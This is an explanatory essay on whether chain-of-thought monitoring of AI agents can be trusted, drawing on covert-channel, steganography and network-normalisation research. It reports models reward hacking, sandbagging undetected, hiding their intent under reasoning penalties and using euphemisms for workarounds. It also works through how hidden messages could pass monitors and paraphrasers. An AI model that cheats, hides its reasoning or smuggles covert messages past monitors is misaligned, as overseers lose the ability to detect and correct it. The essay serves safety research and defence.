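The case for continuing to rely on the chain of thought rests on the necessity argument. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that if a harmful task is too hard for a model to do without written reasoning, the reasoning will show what the model is doing. In earlier studies, models had followed a hint in the question without mentioning it, but they could answer those questions without writing. The chain of thought could justify an answer the model already had, as when the shopper's remark settled whether £20 was enough. On a harder problem, the model has no answer to justify until it has worked one out in writing.

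Pachocki describes OpenAI's approach in similar terms. Chain-of-thought monitoring can cover the ability a model gains by reasoning in text, but it is not guaranteed to reveal what the model can do without such reasoning. Each increase in the no-CoT horizon therefore moves some tasks out of the monitor's reach. The dispute is about the tasks that still require written reasoning, and the evidence on those is mixed.

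OpenAI's test with the hidden maths problem, which the monitor detected every time, supports it. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from October, the result was different. Its explanation is that a task can need written reasoning even when the part that the monitor is looking for doesn't. The paper distinguishes four levels of necessity, and uses the example of a model that diagnoses a patient while a monitor tries to tell whether the patient's age affected the answer:

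| Level | What the model needs to write down | How age might enter the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The case is easy enough to diagnose without any written steps |
| 1 | Something, in order to reach the answer | The model must first convert the laboratory results into familiar units, and can then allow for age in a single pass |
| 2 | Reasoning that age can't be separated from | Age slightly biases many of the written steps |
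| 3 | A long, unbroken stretch of work on age itself | The model has to reason about age over many consecutive tokens |

Bürger and colleagues tested the lower levels with four open-weight models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. One task was to diagnose thyroid disease from a patient's record. The researchers counted the chain of thought as necessary only if the model reached the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time without it. They then removed one detail from the record, such as the patient's sex, and measured how much less often the model was right.

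Suppose a model is right in 50% of its attempts when the record gives the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't. Then at least 10 of every 50 correct answers, or 20%, must have depended on the patient's sex. If that influence appears in the chain of thought for only 1% of correct answers, it is written down for at most a twentieth of the answers that depended on the patient's sex.

The results were close to this. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required written reasoning, and a clinical detail influenced at least 24%. Both influences almost always went unmentioned in the chains of thought. The model couldn't have written these to justify an answer it already had, because it would hardly ever have found the answer without writing. The researchers also found failures at level 2.

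This is weaker evidence about dangerous behaviour than it may seem, because the tasks were harmless and the models were well behind the frontier. A doctor might also fail to mention that a patient's sex had made one diagnosis more likely, and such a small influence on a judgement is very different from a plan. Bürger and colleagues expect the chain of thought to become monitorable at level 3, if the stretch of reasoning is long enough and the model hasn't learned to control, disguise or garble it. The hidden maths problem was almost certainly at level 3, since Astra needed at least 1,000 tokens for it, so the two findings are compatible.

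Whether a monitor can catch a kind of misbehaviour from the text depends partly on how much reasoning the model has to write down to carry it out. A long attack on an unfamiliar computer system probably requires a lot of written planning. Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, may not. The model has to write out its work on the test question, but it could choose to get the answer wrong within a single pass through the network. OpenAI found that when it pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag without being detected.

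Even long notes for a harmful plan may not reveal it, because notes can be useful without stating their purpose. "Cup 2 after four swaps" records where the ball is, but not why anyone is tracking it. An embezzler could fill a notebook with invoice dates, approval limits and the auditor's holidays, all of which a conscientious accountant might also write down. Similarly, an agent that maintains a company's servers has good reasons to record when the backups run and which accounts can delete them, but someone who wanted to destroy the data would need the same list.

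The necessity argument therefore holds only if the harmful part of a task requires written reasoning that honest work wouldn't. The hidden maths problem met that condition, but the server agent's list doesn't. The list becomes suspicious only once the agent starts deleting backups, so a monitor would have to see that action as well as the notes.

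## Covert channels and paraphrase

The server agent's list of backups could also carry an unrelated message. Six entries can appear in 720 orders, so a second agent that knew how to interpret the order could extract roughly nine bits from it. Every entry would be true, and a monitor that read only the entries would find nothing wrong.

The order of the list would then be a covert channel. Computer scientists have studied such channels since the early 1970s. They have proved that, under certain assumptions, a careful sender can make a hidden message undetectable, and they have found ways to limit how much information gets through.

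### Programs that leak

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to stop a program from passing a customer's private data to the program's owner. A tax program, for example, needs the customer's income but shouldn't report it to the company that wrote the program. Leaks are harder for the customer to detect than wrong answers because they usually leave no evidence.

Some leaks are obvious, such as a program that writes the data to a file its owner can open. Others use things that nobody meant for communication. If the owner receives a copy of the bill, the tax program can encode the customer's income in the amount it charges. If the computer doesn't let one program write to a file while another is reading it, the tax program can open a file to signal a 1 and close it to signal a 0. The owner's program reads the bit by trying to write to the same file. The tax program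 can also send a message by switching between heavy calculation and heavy use of the disk, which changes how fast other programs on the machine run.

Other users also affect the machine's speed, so this last channel is noisy. But Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will get the message through as long as the program has any effect on that speed. A smaller effect only makes the channel slower.

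Lampson's solution was to let the customer decide in advance everything that goes into these channels, including the bill and the program's apparent speed. The operating system would enforce the decision by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk reads. Lampson expected this to be expensive, and suggested that a customer who could accept some leakage might limit its rate instead. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. An AI agent that names files, orders its tool calls and words its own reports has many more such channels than a tax program.

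### The prisoners and the warden

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, described two prisoners who want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters only if he can read everything in them. Simmons had come across this problem while working on nuclear test ban treaties. One country would place sensors on another's territory, and the host would want to read every report they sent. The sensors' owner would want proof that the host hadn't forged the reports, so each report needed a readable message and an authentication code.

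Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, showed how a digital signature, which proves that a message is authentic, could also carry a hidden message. Some signature schemes require the signer to choose a random number for each message. The signer can use the hidden message in place of that number, and an accomplice who knows the secret signing key can recover the hidden message.

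The small numbers from the TLS example illustrate this. The signer's secret is 6, and everyone knows the prime 23, the base 5 and the number 8, which is the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23. The signer wants to send the open message 9 and the hidden message 7.

1. The signer raises 5 to the power 7, divides by 23 and gets the remainder 17. This is the first half of the signature.
2. The signer looks for a number y such that 6 × 17 + 7 × y leaves the remainder 9, the open message, when divided by 22. The number 15 works, because 102 + 105 = 207, which is 9 more than 198. This is the second half.
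3. The warden checks the signature (17, 15) against the public numbers and finds it valid.
4. The accomplice, who knows the secret 6, solves the same equation for the number that the signer multiplied by 15, and gets 7.

The warden has read the whole open message, and nothing is hidden in it. With numbers of realistic size, detecting the hidden message would be as hard as breaking the signature scheme.

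Agents also produce values that are supposed to be random, such as temporary file names and passwords. A developer can apply Lampson's solution and close this channel by having ordinary software, rather than the model, generate the values.

### What "undetectable" means

Simmons's method requires a random number that the hidden message can replace. Ordinary text has no such obvious place for a hidden message, so whether anyone can detect one depends on how the text would have looked without it.

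In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a definition based on this comparison. P(x) is the probability that an innocent writer produces message x, and Q(x) is the probability that a writer who is hiding something produces it. The relative entropy, the sum of P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)) over all messages, measures how different the two writers look. If it is zero, each message is equally likely to come from either writer, and even a warden with unlimited computing power can only guess.

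Suppose a clerk opens 70% of her emails with "Hi" and 30% with "Hello". She then starts using the greeting to send random bits, so each appears half the time. The relative entropy between the old and new greeting frequencies is 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.5), or about 0.12 bits per email. If a warden sees one email and never accuses an innocent clerk, he must miss her at least 92% of the time, because 2⁻⁰·¹² is about 0.92. Over 100 independent emails, the relative entropy is about 12 bits, and the minimum miss rate falls to about 0.03%.

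She could instead use a code that produced "Hi" 70% of the time. Each email would then carry 0.88 bits instead of one, and the relative entropy would be zero. But she would have to know her own habits exactly. Anderson observed in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* that the danger for the prisoners is that the warden may have a better model of innocent messages than they do.

*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) considers a warden with limited computing power and a sender who can draw examples of innocent text but doesn't know how probable each one is. The sender and receiver share a secret key, which they use to compute a 0 or a 1 from any sentence and its position in the text. To send a bit, the sender draws a sentence that could innocently come next and computes its value. If the value is wrong, she draws another. The receiver recovers the hidden message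 by computing the value of each sentence.

When the sender has only two equally likely sentences to choose from, both have a one in four chance of having the wrong value, so the sender also uses an error-correcting code. Every sentence the warden sees came from the innocent source, and without the key he can't distinguish the sentences' values from coin tosses.

Hopper and colleagues proved that secure steganography of this kind exists if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Raising 5 to a secret power seems to be one when the numbers are large. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but TLS would be insecure without them.

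The proof has some demanding assumptions:

- The sender and receiver already share a secret key.
- No single continuation of the text ever has a probability of one half or more.
- The sender has a perfect source of innocent text, which can be rewound and can produce a fresh, independent continuation each time.

A person can't meet the last condition, because someone who has just thought of one sentence won't think of the next one independently. A program that runs a language model can come much closer, since it can return to the same point and sample again. *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) cites several schemes that hide bits in the way a program samples a language model's words. Matthew Green, the cryptographer who examined encrypted reasoning, co-authored one of them.

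In these schemes the program hides the message, and an agent's developer normally controls that program. The model can't sample a sentence and discard it before anyone sees it. It would have to do an equivalent calculation in its activations while also choosing sensible words. Copies of one model could share a key through their weights, but the developer has those weights too, even if finding a key in them would be very hard. The theorem therefore rules out a monitor that is guaranteed to detect every hidden message, but it gives little evidence about whether an agent could send one.

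It also assumes that the warden reads messages without changing them. Hopper and colleagues note that a warden who could replace every message with a new, innocent one would destroy anything hidden in the originals. They designed schemes that survive limited changes, such as altering up to 1% of the bits, but thought the most general scheme impractical.

### Rewriting traffic into a standard form

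American postal censors in the Second World War both read and changed messages. According to Anderson, they deleted lovers' Xs from letters, moved the hands of watches and reworded telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The rewording kept the message's meaning but disrupted whatever the exact word was supposed to convey.

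Network engineers later built a device that changed traffic for a similar reason. *Network Intrusion Detection* (2001), by Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, addresses attackers who send packets that a monitor and the destination computer interpret differently. Paxson's monitor Bro, which observed traffic without changing it, was vulnerable to this.

Suppose an attacker sends each of the four letters of "root" together with a decoy letter for the same position, and the decoys spell "nice". Some computers keep the first copy they receive and others keep the second. The attacker can also set some packets to expire after they pass the monitor but before they reach the destination. The monitor then has to check 16 possible words, including "root", "nice" and "rice", and longer messages quickly produce too many to track.

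A traffic normaliser sits in the path and removes the ambiguity from packets before they reach the monitor. Here, it could keep whichever letter arrived first in each position and replace any later copy with it. The destination and the monitor would then receive the same text, even if it was the meaningless "noct". Handley and colleagues went through the packet headers field by field and found more than 70 such changes a normaliser could make. They estimated that a normaliser running on an ordinary computer could keep up with a 100-megabit connection in both directions.

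Normalising can disrupt innocent traffic. Every packet carries a counter that limits how many routers it can pass through, and a normaliser can raise a low counter so that the packet doesn't expire before it reaches its destination. But this breaks traceroute, a tool that deliberately uses low counters to map the route to another computer. The normaliser must also store details of every open connection, so an attacker can try to exhaust its memory. Handley and colleagues left each site to decide how much disruption to accept.

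They also wrote that a normaliser can do little about covert channels if the attacker controls the computers at both ends. Those computers can exchange standard, unambiguous packets whose contents have a meaning only the attacker knows, and if the contents are encrypted, the normaliser can't rewrite them.

### Setting a daily limit

Companies that block most outgoing traffic usually still let their computers look up site names through DNS. A lookup for any name ending in attacker.com eventually reaches a server run by that domain's owner, so malware inside the company can send out stolen data by encoding it in the names it looks up.

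Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues explain in *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS* (2013) that a monitor can't detect covert messages by checking DNS lookups one at a time. Malware could send one bit a day by looking up either www.attacker.com or mail.attacker.com, and each lookup would seem normal. They chose to tolerate small leaks, so their system estimates the most data each computer could have sent to each domain in a day and alerts an analyst only if the estimate is above 4 kB.

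The estimate relies on lossless compression. A compressed file contains everything needed to rebuild the original, so anything hidden in a day's lookups must also be in their compressed record. The hidden message therefore can't be larger than that record, whatever code the sender used. The system compresses the names, types and timing of the lookups separately, tries several compression methods on each, and adds up the smallest results. Timing matters because one lookup a second, timed to the nearest millisecond, could carry about 108 kB a day. When the researchers sent files of known size through four DNS channels, the estimates were 5% to 11% too high.

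They then analysed 230 billion lookups from networks in the United States and China and confirmed 59 tunnels. Staff at one laboratory had set up two of them to get free internet access from paid Wi-Fi hotspots. Most of the others belonged to commercial services for evading censorship or Wi-Fi charges. These turned up in data that combined lookups from many computers, for which the researchers used a 10 kB limit. At organisations where they could distinguish individual computers, analysts would have had one or two domains a week to investigate with the 4 kB limit. At one of these organisations, a 256-byte limit would have produced about fifty times as many.

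Over a year, 4 kB a day adds up to about 1.5 MB. A 32-byte encryption key would fit into one day's allowance 128 times, so the limit protects a customer database much better than it protects a key. Malware could also divide its message among several domains or several computers. Paxson and colleagues thought doing both might be "exceedingly difficult to detect".

A daily limit of 4 kB on the compressed size of a computer's DNS lookups wouldn't transfer well to agent text. Most computers look up the same few names repeatedly, so their lookups compress to almost nothing. English prose takes up roughly one bit per letter even after very good compression, so a 1,000-word report compresses to about 600 bytes. An honest agent would exceed the limit with its seventh such report of the day.

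A developer can usefully limit how much an agent leaks by restricting what it may write. If an agent can only report its progress by choosing one of eight status codes, each report carries at most three bits, whatever the agent intends. Lampson suggested restricting bills in the same way, and thought a fixed format could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. But the agent could then no longer tell its user that three photos had no date unless someone had provided a code for it.

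### Paraphrase as evasion and as defence

A monitor that searched agent text for phrases such as "Let's hack" would work like a DPI device matching signatures and be just as easy to evade. A model could write "let's take the shortcut" instead, much as file-sharers scrambled the words "BitTorrent protocol". The model wouldn't need a key, because any reader of English could understand the new wording.

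Rewording is much less effective against a language model that reads for meaning. To get past such a monitor, an agent has to leave something out or describe it misleadingly, as GPT-6 Astra did when it used euphemisms for its workarounds. That changes what a reader learns from the text, so it isn't really a paraphrase.

The developer can also use paraphrase as a defence, by having another model reword everything an agent writes before anyone else reads it. Rewording would destroy a message hidden in the choice between "big" and "large", but the instructions and facts in the text would mostly survive. A middlebox can't alter TLS traffic this way, because the receiver rejects any altered record.

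How well this works depends on what carries the hidden message. According to Anderson, an active warden can remove a hidden message completely if he understands the communication at least as well as the prisoners do and the hidden information separates cleanly from the rest. If it doesn't separate cleanly, he can only add noise and reduce the rate of hidden communication.

### How much a paraphraser leaves behind

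Suppose a text contains 50 places where the writer could use either of two equally suitable words. The choices can form 2⁵⁰ patterns, so they can carry 50 bits. If a paraphraser then swaps each of these words for its alternative with probability p, independently of the others, at most 50(1 − H(p)) bits can still get through reliably, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the uncertainty about whether a given word has changed.

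At p = 0.1, H(p) is about 0.469, so the capacity is 50 × (1 − 0.469), or about 26.5 bits. A paraphraser that changes one word in ten removes almost half of the capacity, because the receiver doesn't know which words changed. The table shows the capacity at other values of p, and how many texts a sender would need to send a 256-bit encryption key.

| Probability that a word changes | Capacity of one text | Texts needed for a 256-bit key |
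|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 bits | 6 |
| 0.1 | About 26.5 bits | 10 |
| 0.4 | About 1.5 bits | 177 |
| 0.49 | About 0.014 bits | About 17,700 |
| 0.5 | 0 | Impossible |

These are theoretical minimums, and a practical code would need more texts. But even a crude code works well. At p = 0.4, a sender could use all 50 words to send one bit, and a receiver who took the majority would read the bit correctly about 92% of the time.

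A paraphraser that changes half the words at random reduces the covert channel's capacity to zero. Changing 90% of them would leave as much information as changing 10%, since the receiver could reverse every choice. A paraphraser could also reduce the capacity to zero by always writing "big" and never "large", as a normaliser would.

Any capacity above zero adds up if an agent writes enough. At p = 0.4, a million texts could carry about 180 kB, and even at 0.49 they could carry about 1.8 kB, enough for 56 encryption keys. Popular models write millions of messages a day. To use this capacity, though, somebody would have to collect the messages, know which ones belonged together and know the code. Most users see only their own conversations, so a person outside the company would find this difficult. It would be much easier in a system where thousands of copies of a model read one another's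 messages.

The formula also holds only if the paraphraser is equally likely to change every choice. Suppose it randomises 45 of the 50 choices completely but leaves the other five unchanged, perhaps because they concern the order of the steps. On average it changes 45% of the choices, for which the formula gives about 0.4 bits, but the five unchanged choices alone carry five bits. A developer who measured only the average amount of rewording would badly underestimate how much information still gets through.

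In 2023 Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt trained a model to hide bits in its reasoning text and tested paraphrasing as a countermeasure. According to Zhou and May, Roger and Greenblatt argued that rewording the text largely closed the channel, and paraphrasing became the standard defence. Zhou and May found that some signals survive an ordinary paraphrase, but that a paraphraser with better information about what to remove can eliminate most of them.

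### The cost of rewriting a model's own reasoning

Paraphrasing seems to do little harm to reasoning that is already complete. Zhou and May took chains of thought for maths and science questions, removed the final answers and asked the same models to work out the answers from what remained. The models' accuracy with paraphrased reasoning was within about 1% of their accuracy with the original. Making them answer without any reasoning lowered accuracy by 20 to 43 percentage points.

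In these tests, the paraphraser started only after the model had finished reasoning. Paraphrasing at that point can disrupt a message to someone else, but it can't stop the model from using a code itself. In the soup recipe that keeps a running total, the model has already added up the shopping bill by the time it writes the last line. To prevent this, a paraphraser would have to reword each line before the model read it back.

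To do that, the program running the agent would pause the model after every paragraph or so and have a second model reword what it had written. The program would then replace the original text in the transcript with the new version and let the first model continue. If the two models were about the same size, this would roughly double the computing power spent on writing. The agent would also have to wait for each paraphrase and process the new wording before continuing.

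Mistakes would also matter more, because if the paraphraser changed an exact figure or a file name, the model would carry the error into later steps, as it would if it misread a private code. The developer could forbid changes to numbers, names and code, but then a model could hide bits in those, for instance in the last digit of a rough estimate. Like the operators of a normaliser, the developer would have to break more legitimate work to close more channels.

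Rewording can also remove evidence. The invented words "marn" and "tolo" would alert a monitor, but a paraphraser might replace them with a plausible guess. The monitor should read the original text, even if the model continues from the paraphrase. A developer who keeps both versions can run the task with each and compare the results. If the model does much worse with the paraphrase, the original wording may have carried information beyond its plain meaning, although a clumsy paraphrase could have the same effect.

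Messages between agents are easier to rewrite than reasoning. Each message is complete before it is sent, so a program can reword it once in transit without interrupting the sender's work. The program could also standardize tool calls by sorting their options and removing comments from code, since neither usually affects the result. Zhou and May's tests are much closer to rewriting messages than to rewriting in the middle of a task. Nobody has shown that a frontier model can do long, difficult work while another model keeps rewording its notes.

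## What pushes agent text towards or away from being readable

Website owners chose HTTPS openly, and any visitor could see the result in the address bar. AI developers seldom decide so directly whether a model's reasoning will be readable. Its readability usually shifts as a by-product of changes to the model's training, architecture or running costs. Some of these changes make the reasoning easier to read, so the pressure towards unreadable text is less steady than the argument from encryption requires.

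### Penalties for bad thoughts

If a monitor can catch a model planning to cheat, a developer might also want to use the monitor in training. The developer would lower the model's reward whenever the monitor found such a plan, hoping the model would stop cheating.

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the first demonstration of what can go wrong. They used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model on programming tasks, rewarding it when its code passed automatic tests. The model learned to pass some tests without doing the work, for example by ending the program before the tests ran, a behavior known as reward hacking. A weaker model that monitored the chain of thought caught these hacks far more accurately than a monitor that saw only the actions. The researchers then included the chain-of-thought monitor's verdict in the reward.

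A little of this training made the model more capable and better behaved, but with too much, it hid its intention while still cheating at a significant rate. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary on the paper, quotes the researchers' warning that this can happen quickly. They suggested that developers might have to accept a "monitorability tax" by leaving the chain of thought alone even when a penalty would improve behaviour in the short term.

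A simplified scoring system shows how this could happen. Suppose passing the tests earns 10 points, an honest attempt passes 30% of the time, and cheating always passes. Honest attempts then average 3 points. If the monitor deducts 8 points whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, cheating openly scores 2 points, less than the honest average. But cheating without mentioning it still scores 10. The model may take a while to find that option, but once it does, more training will strongly favour it.

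In some later experiments, but not all, the reasoning stayed legible despite similar pressure. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed that the damage occurs when the reward for the text conflicts with the reward for the result, so that no honest description of the work could earn both. Requiring a model to reason in capital letters creates no such conflict, because the model can still describe its cheating in capitals. In their tests, monitorability fell sharply under conflicting rewards and stayed high otherwise. Conflicting rewards were also harder for models to learn, so legible reasoning seems to be a default that takes considerable training to override.

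A developer can avoid this kind of conflict by scoring only answers and actions, but *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found two ways that this can still obscure the reasoning. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to produce safe-looking reasoning as well. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces that reasoning. The paper introduced a change to training to address each problem.

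### Accidental grading

Developers have also trained on reasoning by mistake. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that in some reinforcement learning runs it had given the chain of thought to the language models whose scores helped set the reward. The runs were for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several of OpenAI's Instant and mini models. OpenAI found the errors by scanning past runs with a system it had built to detect such training automatically.

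Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that Anthropic made a similar mistake, exposing the reasoning of its Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 models in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes.

OpenAI checked whether seeing the chain of thought changed the graders' scores and found no easily measured effect. It also tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and that score stayed fairly constant. For GPT-5.4 Instant, the company repeated the training and again found no effect on the monitorability score. OpenAI concluded that monitorability had not clearly fallen, but it couldn't rule out effects that were harder to measure.

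Redwood, a non-profit AI safety group, saw an early draft and mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern about deploying the affected models. Most of the remaining concern was about statements too rare for either test to detect.

The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in one in a thousand of those attempts, and the grader marked it down each time. That would be only 15 in every million training attempts, but if the training run involved ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guessed it might have, those attempts would contain about 150 million tokens. The model might have learned to stop mentioning such goals without any change in its monitorability score. The reviewer thought this kind of suppression was unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3%.

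OpenAI had also deliberately put pressure on the reasoning in experiments. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accidental grading had in any released model, and the reasoning didn't change substantially. Redwood found this convincing for the properties that OpenAI had tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Whether a model admits to a bad goal might be more sensitive to training. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because OpenAI treats the amount of reinforcement learning it does as commercially sensitive.

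In Redwood's scenario, the chain of thought would probably still reveal a harmful action when the model attempted one. But the developer would lose earlier evidence that the model had bad goals, and might then use the model's outputs to train its successor.

### Better pretraining

Redwood thought that other influences on the reasoning might matter more than this small amount of accidental grading. In a paper published on 10 November 2026, OpenAI measured how four possible influences (pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data) affect no-CoT reasoning and CoT controllability.

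Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a text, and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that appeared, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A model that gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. A better model might give them 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.5.

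OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. One likely reason is that ordinary text often leaves out the working. A textbook may print "47 × 36 = 1,692" without the steps. To predict the answer, a model has to do the multiplication in its activations, and pretraining rewards it for succeeding.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between a model's perplexity and its ability to solve problems without a chain of thought. Developers often change several things between models, so we can't tell from the correlation how much of the improvement comes from better prediction. But it suggests that a developer could make its models harder to monitor just by improving them in the usual way.

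The timing also fits, because developers came to rely on CoT monitoring when models were improving largely by writing down more of their reasoning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines the perplexity figures OpenAI published for its models. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from written reasoning. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and perplexity had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2. The figures are imperfect because OpenAI tested on a small amount of text and changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

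In OpenAI's study, some architectural changes also improved reasoning without a chain of thought. draganover argues that looping, which OpenAI reportedly used in GPT-6 Astra, can add to the effect of better pretraining.

### Reinforcement learning and inherited habits

OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase the other measure, CoT controllability. This seems to contradict the company's March study, in which controllability fell sharply as a small open-weight model went through more reinforcement learning. Both results could be right if the effect depends on what the training rewards. The Allen Institute for AI had trained the small model on mathematics, and a reward for correct answers does not encourage a model to follow instructions about how to word its reasoning, whereas a reward for following users' instructions might.

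Model-generated data can pass habits from one model to the next. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes trains models to imitate the outputs of earlier ones, so a new model might inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. The developer might not know which earlier model had the problem or when it began. A mistake such as accidental grading could affect later models even after the developer had fixed it.

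### Shorter and cheaper reasoning

Written reasoning costs money and keeps the customer waiting, because a model has to compute every token. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, each of its three sizes had about five or six settings for reasoning effort. A customer who chooses a low setting generally pays for less reasoning, and a monitor then has less to read.

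*Monitoring Monitorability* found across several kinds of test that longer chains of thought are typically more monitorable. A developer can shorten them with a length penalty, which lowers the reward for each additional token. In one Google DeepMind experiment, a model had to track a series of coin flips under such a penalty. It began to use abbreviations, and readers could not tell exactly what it was tracking.

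A penalty on length is also likely to remove the sentences most useful to a monitor. In the holiday-photo task, the agent needs to keep the list of files without dates, but it doesn't need to write that it considered guessing. Cutting that sentence would save a few tokens without changing the renamed files.

### Training that makes reasoning more informative

Some training has the opposite effect. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model for correct answers that a program can check, such as the solution to an equation. Researchers had reported that monitorability sometimes rises early in this training, although the training does not target it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tested this claim on several model families and kinds of training data.

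Monitorability improved, but the gain depended heavily on the training data. Diverse tasks helped, as did examples that taught the model to follow instructions. Moderately difficult tasks helped more than very hard ones, which produced almost no gain. Allowing longer texts during training could reduce the gain even when it made the model more capable. In the final tests, monitorability was consistently lower on harder tasks, which is a problem for developers who hope that difficulty will force a model to explain itself.

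*Monitorability as a Free Gift* also looked for the cause. Models became more monitorable as their responses became less varied and as they attended more to the prompt. Attention is how strongly a Transformer draws on earlier tokens when it computes a new one. In many cases, though, the more monitorable models attended less to their own reasoning when they produced the answer. The reasoning and the answer might have agreed because both followed the question closely, rather than because the answer depended on the reasoning. The paper defines monitorability by how faithfully and informatively the text reflects the model's computation, so a gain on that measure might not help anyone catch deliberate misbehaviour.

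Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a more deliberate approach from a paper they published with two colleagues in October. They add a stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the output that follows. Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(C; O) = H(O) − H(O | C)

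H(O) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the chain of thought, and H(O | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a model cheats on half of its attempts at a programming task, the uncertainty about whether it will cheat on the next attempt is one bit. Reasoning that always reveals whether the model will cheat provides the whole bit, reasoning that leaves the reader 90% sure provides about 0.53 bits, and reasoning that is the same either way provides nothing.

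The method needs neither a monitor nor labelled examples of misbehaviour, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. It improved monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately made less monitorable, whether by compressing their reasoning, training them against a monitor or training them on synthetic documents. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from ordinary models.

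However, mutual information doesn't require plain language. If a model wrote "marn" before every cheat and never otherwise, the word would be fully informative to a reader who had learned the pattern. The monitors in these tests could evidently use the improved reasoning, but a frontier model would go through far more training, and its developer would have to keep checking that people could still understand its reasoning.

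Using this method would also mean training the chain of thought directly, which OpenAI has promised not to do with its frontier reasoning models. The promise is meant to prevent the kind of obfuscation Baker and colleagues found, but taken literally, it also rules out a possible fix.

### A benefit that developers share

Readable reasoning is partly a public good. The developer pays for the extra tokens and gives up cheaper designs that would make the reasoning harder to follow, but many of the people who benefit are outside the company. For example, a monitor that stops an agent from attacking another firm's servers protects that firm too. Competitors may also benefit, since one serious incident could damage trust in the whole industry.

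Suppose two developers, A and B, can each keep their models' reasoning readable or switch to a cheaper, unreadable kind. A developer that switches alone takes 10 points' worth of business from the other. Each switch also lowers both developers' scores by 6 points because it raises the risk of an accident. The table shows each developer's score, with A's first.

| | B stays readable | B switches |
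|---|---|---|
| **A stays readable** | 0, 0 | −16, 4 |
| **A switches** | 4, −16 | −12, −12 |

A and B are each 4 points better off switching, whatever the other does, so both switch and end up at −12, although they could have stayed at zero.

But developers also keep some of the benefit for themselves. They can use readable reasoning to find faults in a model, detect cheating during training and investigate incidents. If these uses were worth 5 points to each developer, a company that switched away from readable reasoning would lose more than the 4 points it gained, so both would keep their models readable. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. As monitoring becomes less informative, it will probably become less valuable to developers, and they will be more tempted to switch.

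Site owners, by contrast, each had reason to adopt encryption whatever the others did, because it protected their own customers and cost them little.

### Promises without enforcement

The IETF set out to make mass surveillance harder, whereas leading AI developers have publicly supported readable reasoning. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases. In March 2026 it promised to publish controllability results with its new frontier models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. A month later, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets from the company's monitorability tests, and the scoring code, with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. Other developers can now run the same tests, which makes models easier to compare.

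These promises have probably helped. Without them, a developer might have used a CoT monitor in training as soon as it saw a model cheat, and quickly taught the model to hide its intentions. Publishing measurements also gives outsiders some warning. But OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and released it anyway.

The IETF had no power to force anyone to encrypt either. Its standards spread because browser makers and hosting companies made encryption easy and plain text inconvenient, and because anyone could check whether a site used encryption. Promises about how models are trained are much harder to check. OpenAI itself didn't notice at the time that it was grading some models' reasoning, and an outsider would have had little chance of finding out.

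The promises also leave the pressure from pretraining in place. Even if a developer keeps every grader away from the chain of thought, its models can get steadily better at reasoning without writing out their steps. Premise 3 is strongest here, because every developer wants better prediction for reasons unrelated to evading monitors. The evidence for steady pressure towards private codes is weaker, since the results depend on how the developer trains the model.

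Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send a report to the EU's AI Office by the time a model goes on the market, as Constantin explains. The report covers evaluations and safeguards, and includes five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. OpenAI has signed the whole code. Regulators could learn from such a report that a model had become harder to monitor, but the duty to report this doesn't oblige the company to prevent it. The samples may not help much either, since inputs and outputs are what remains when a model stops writing out its reasoning, as Constantin points out.

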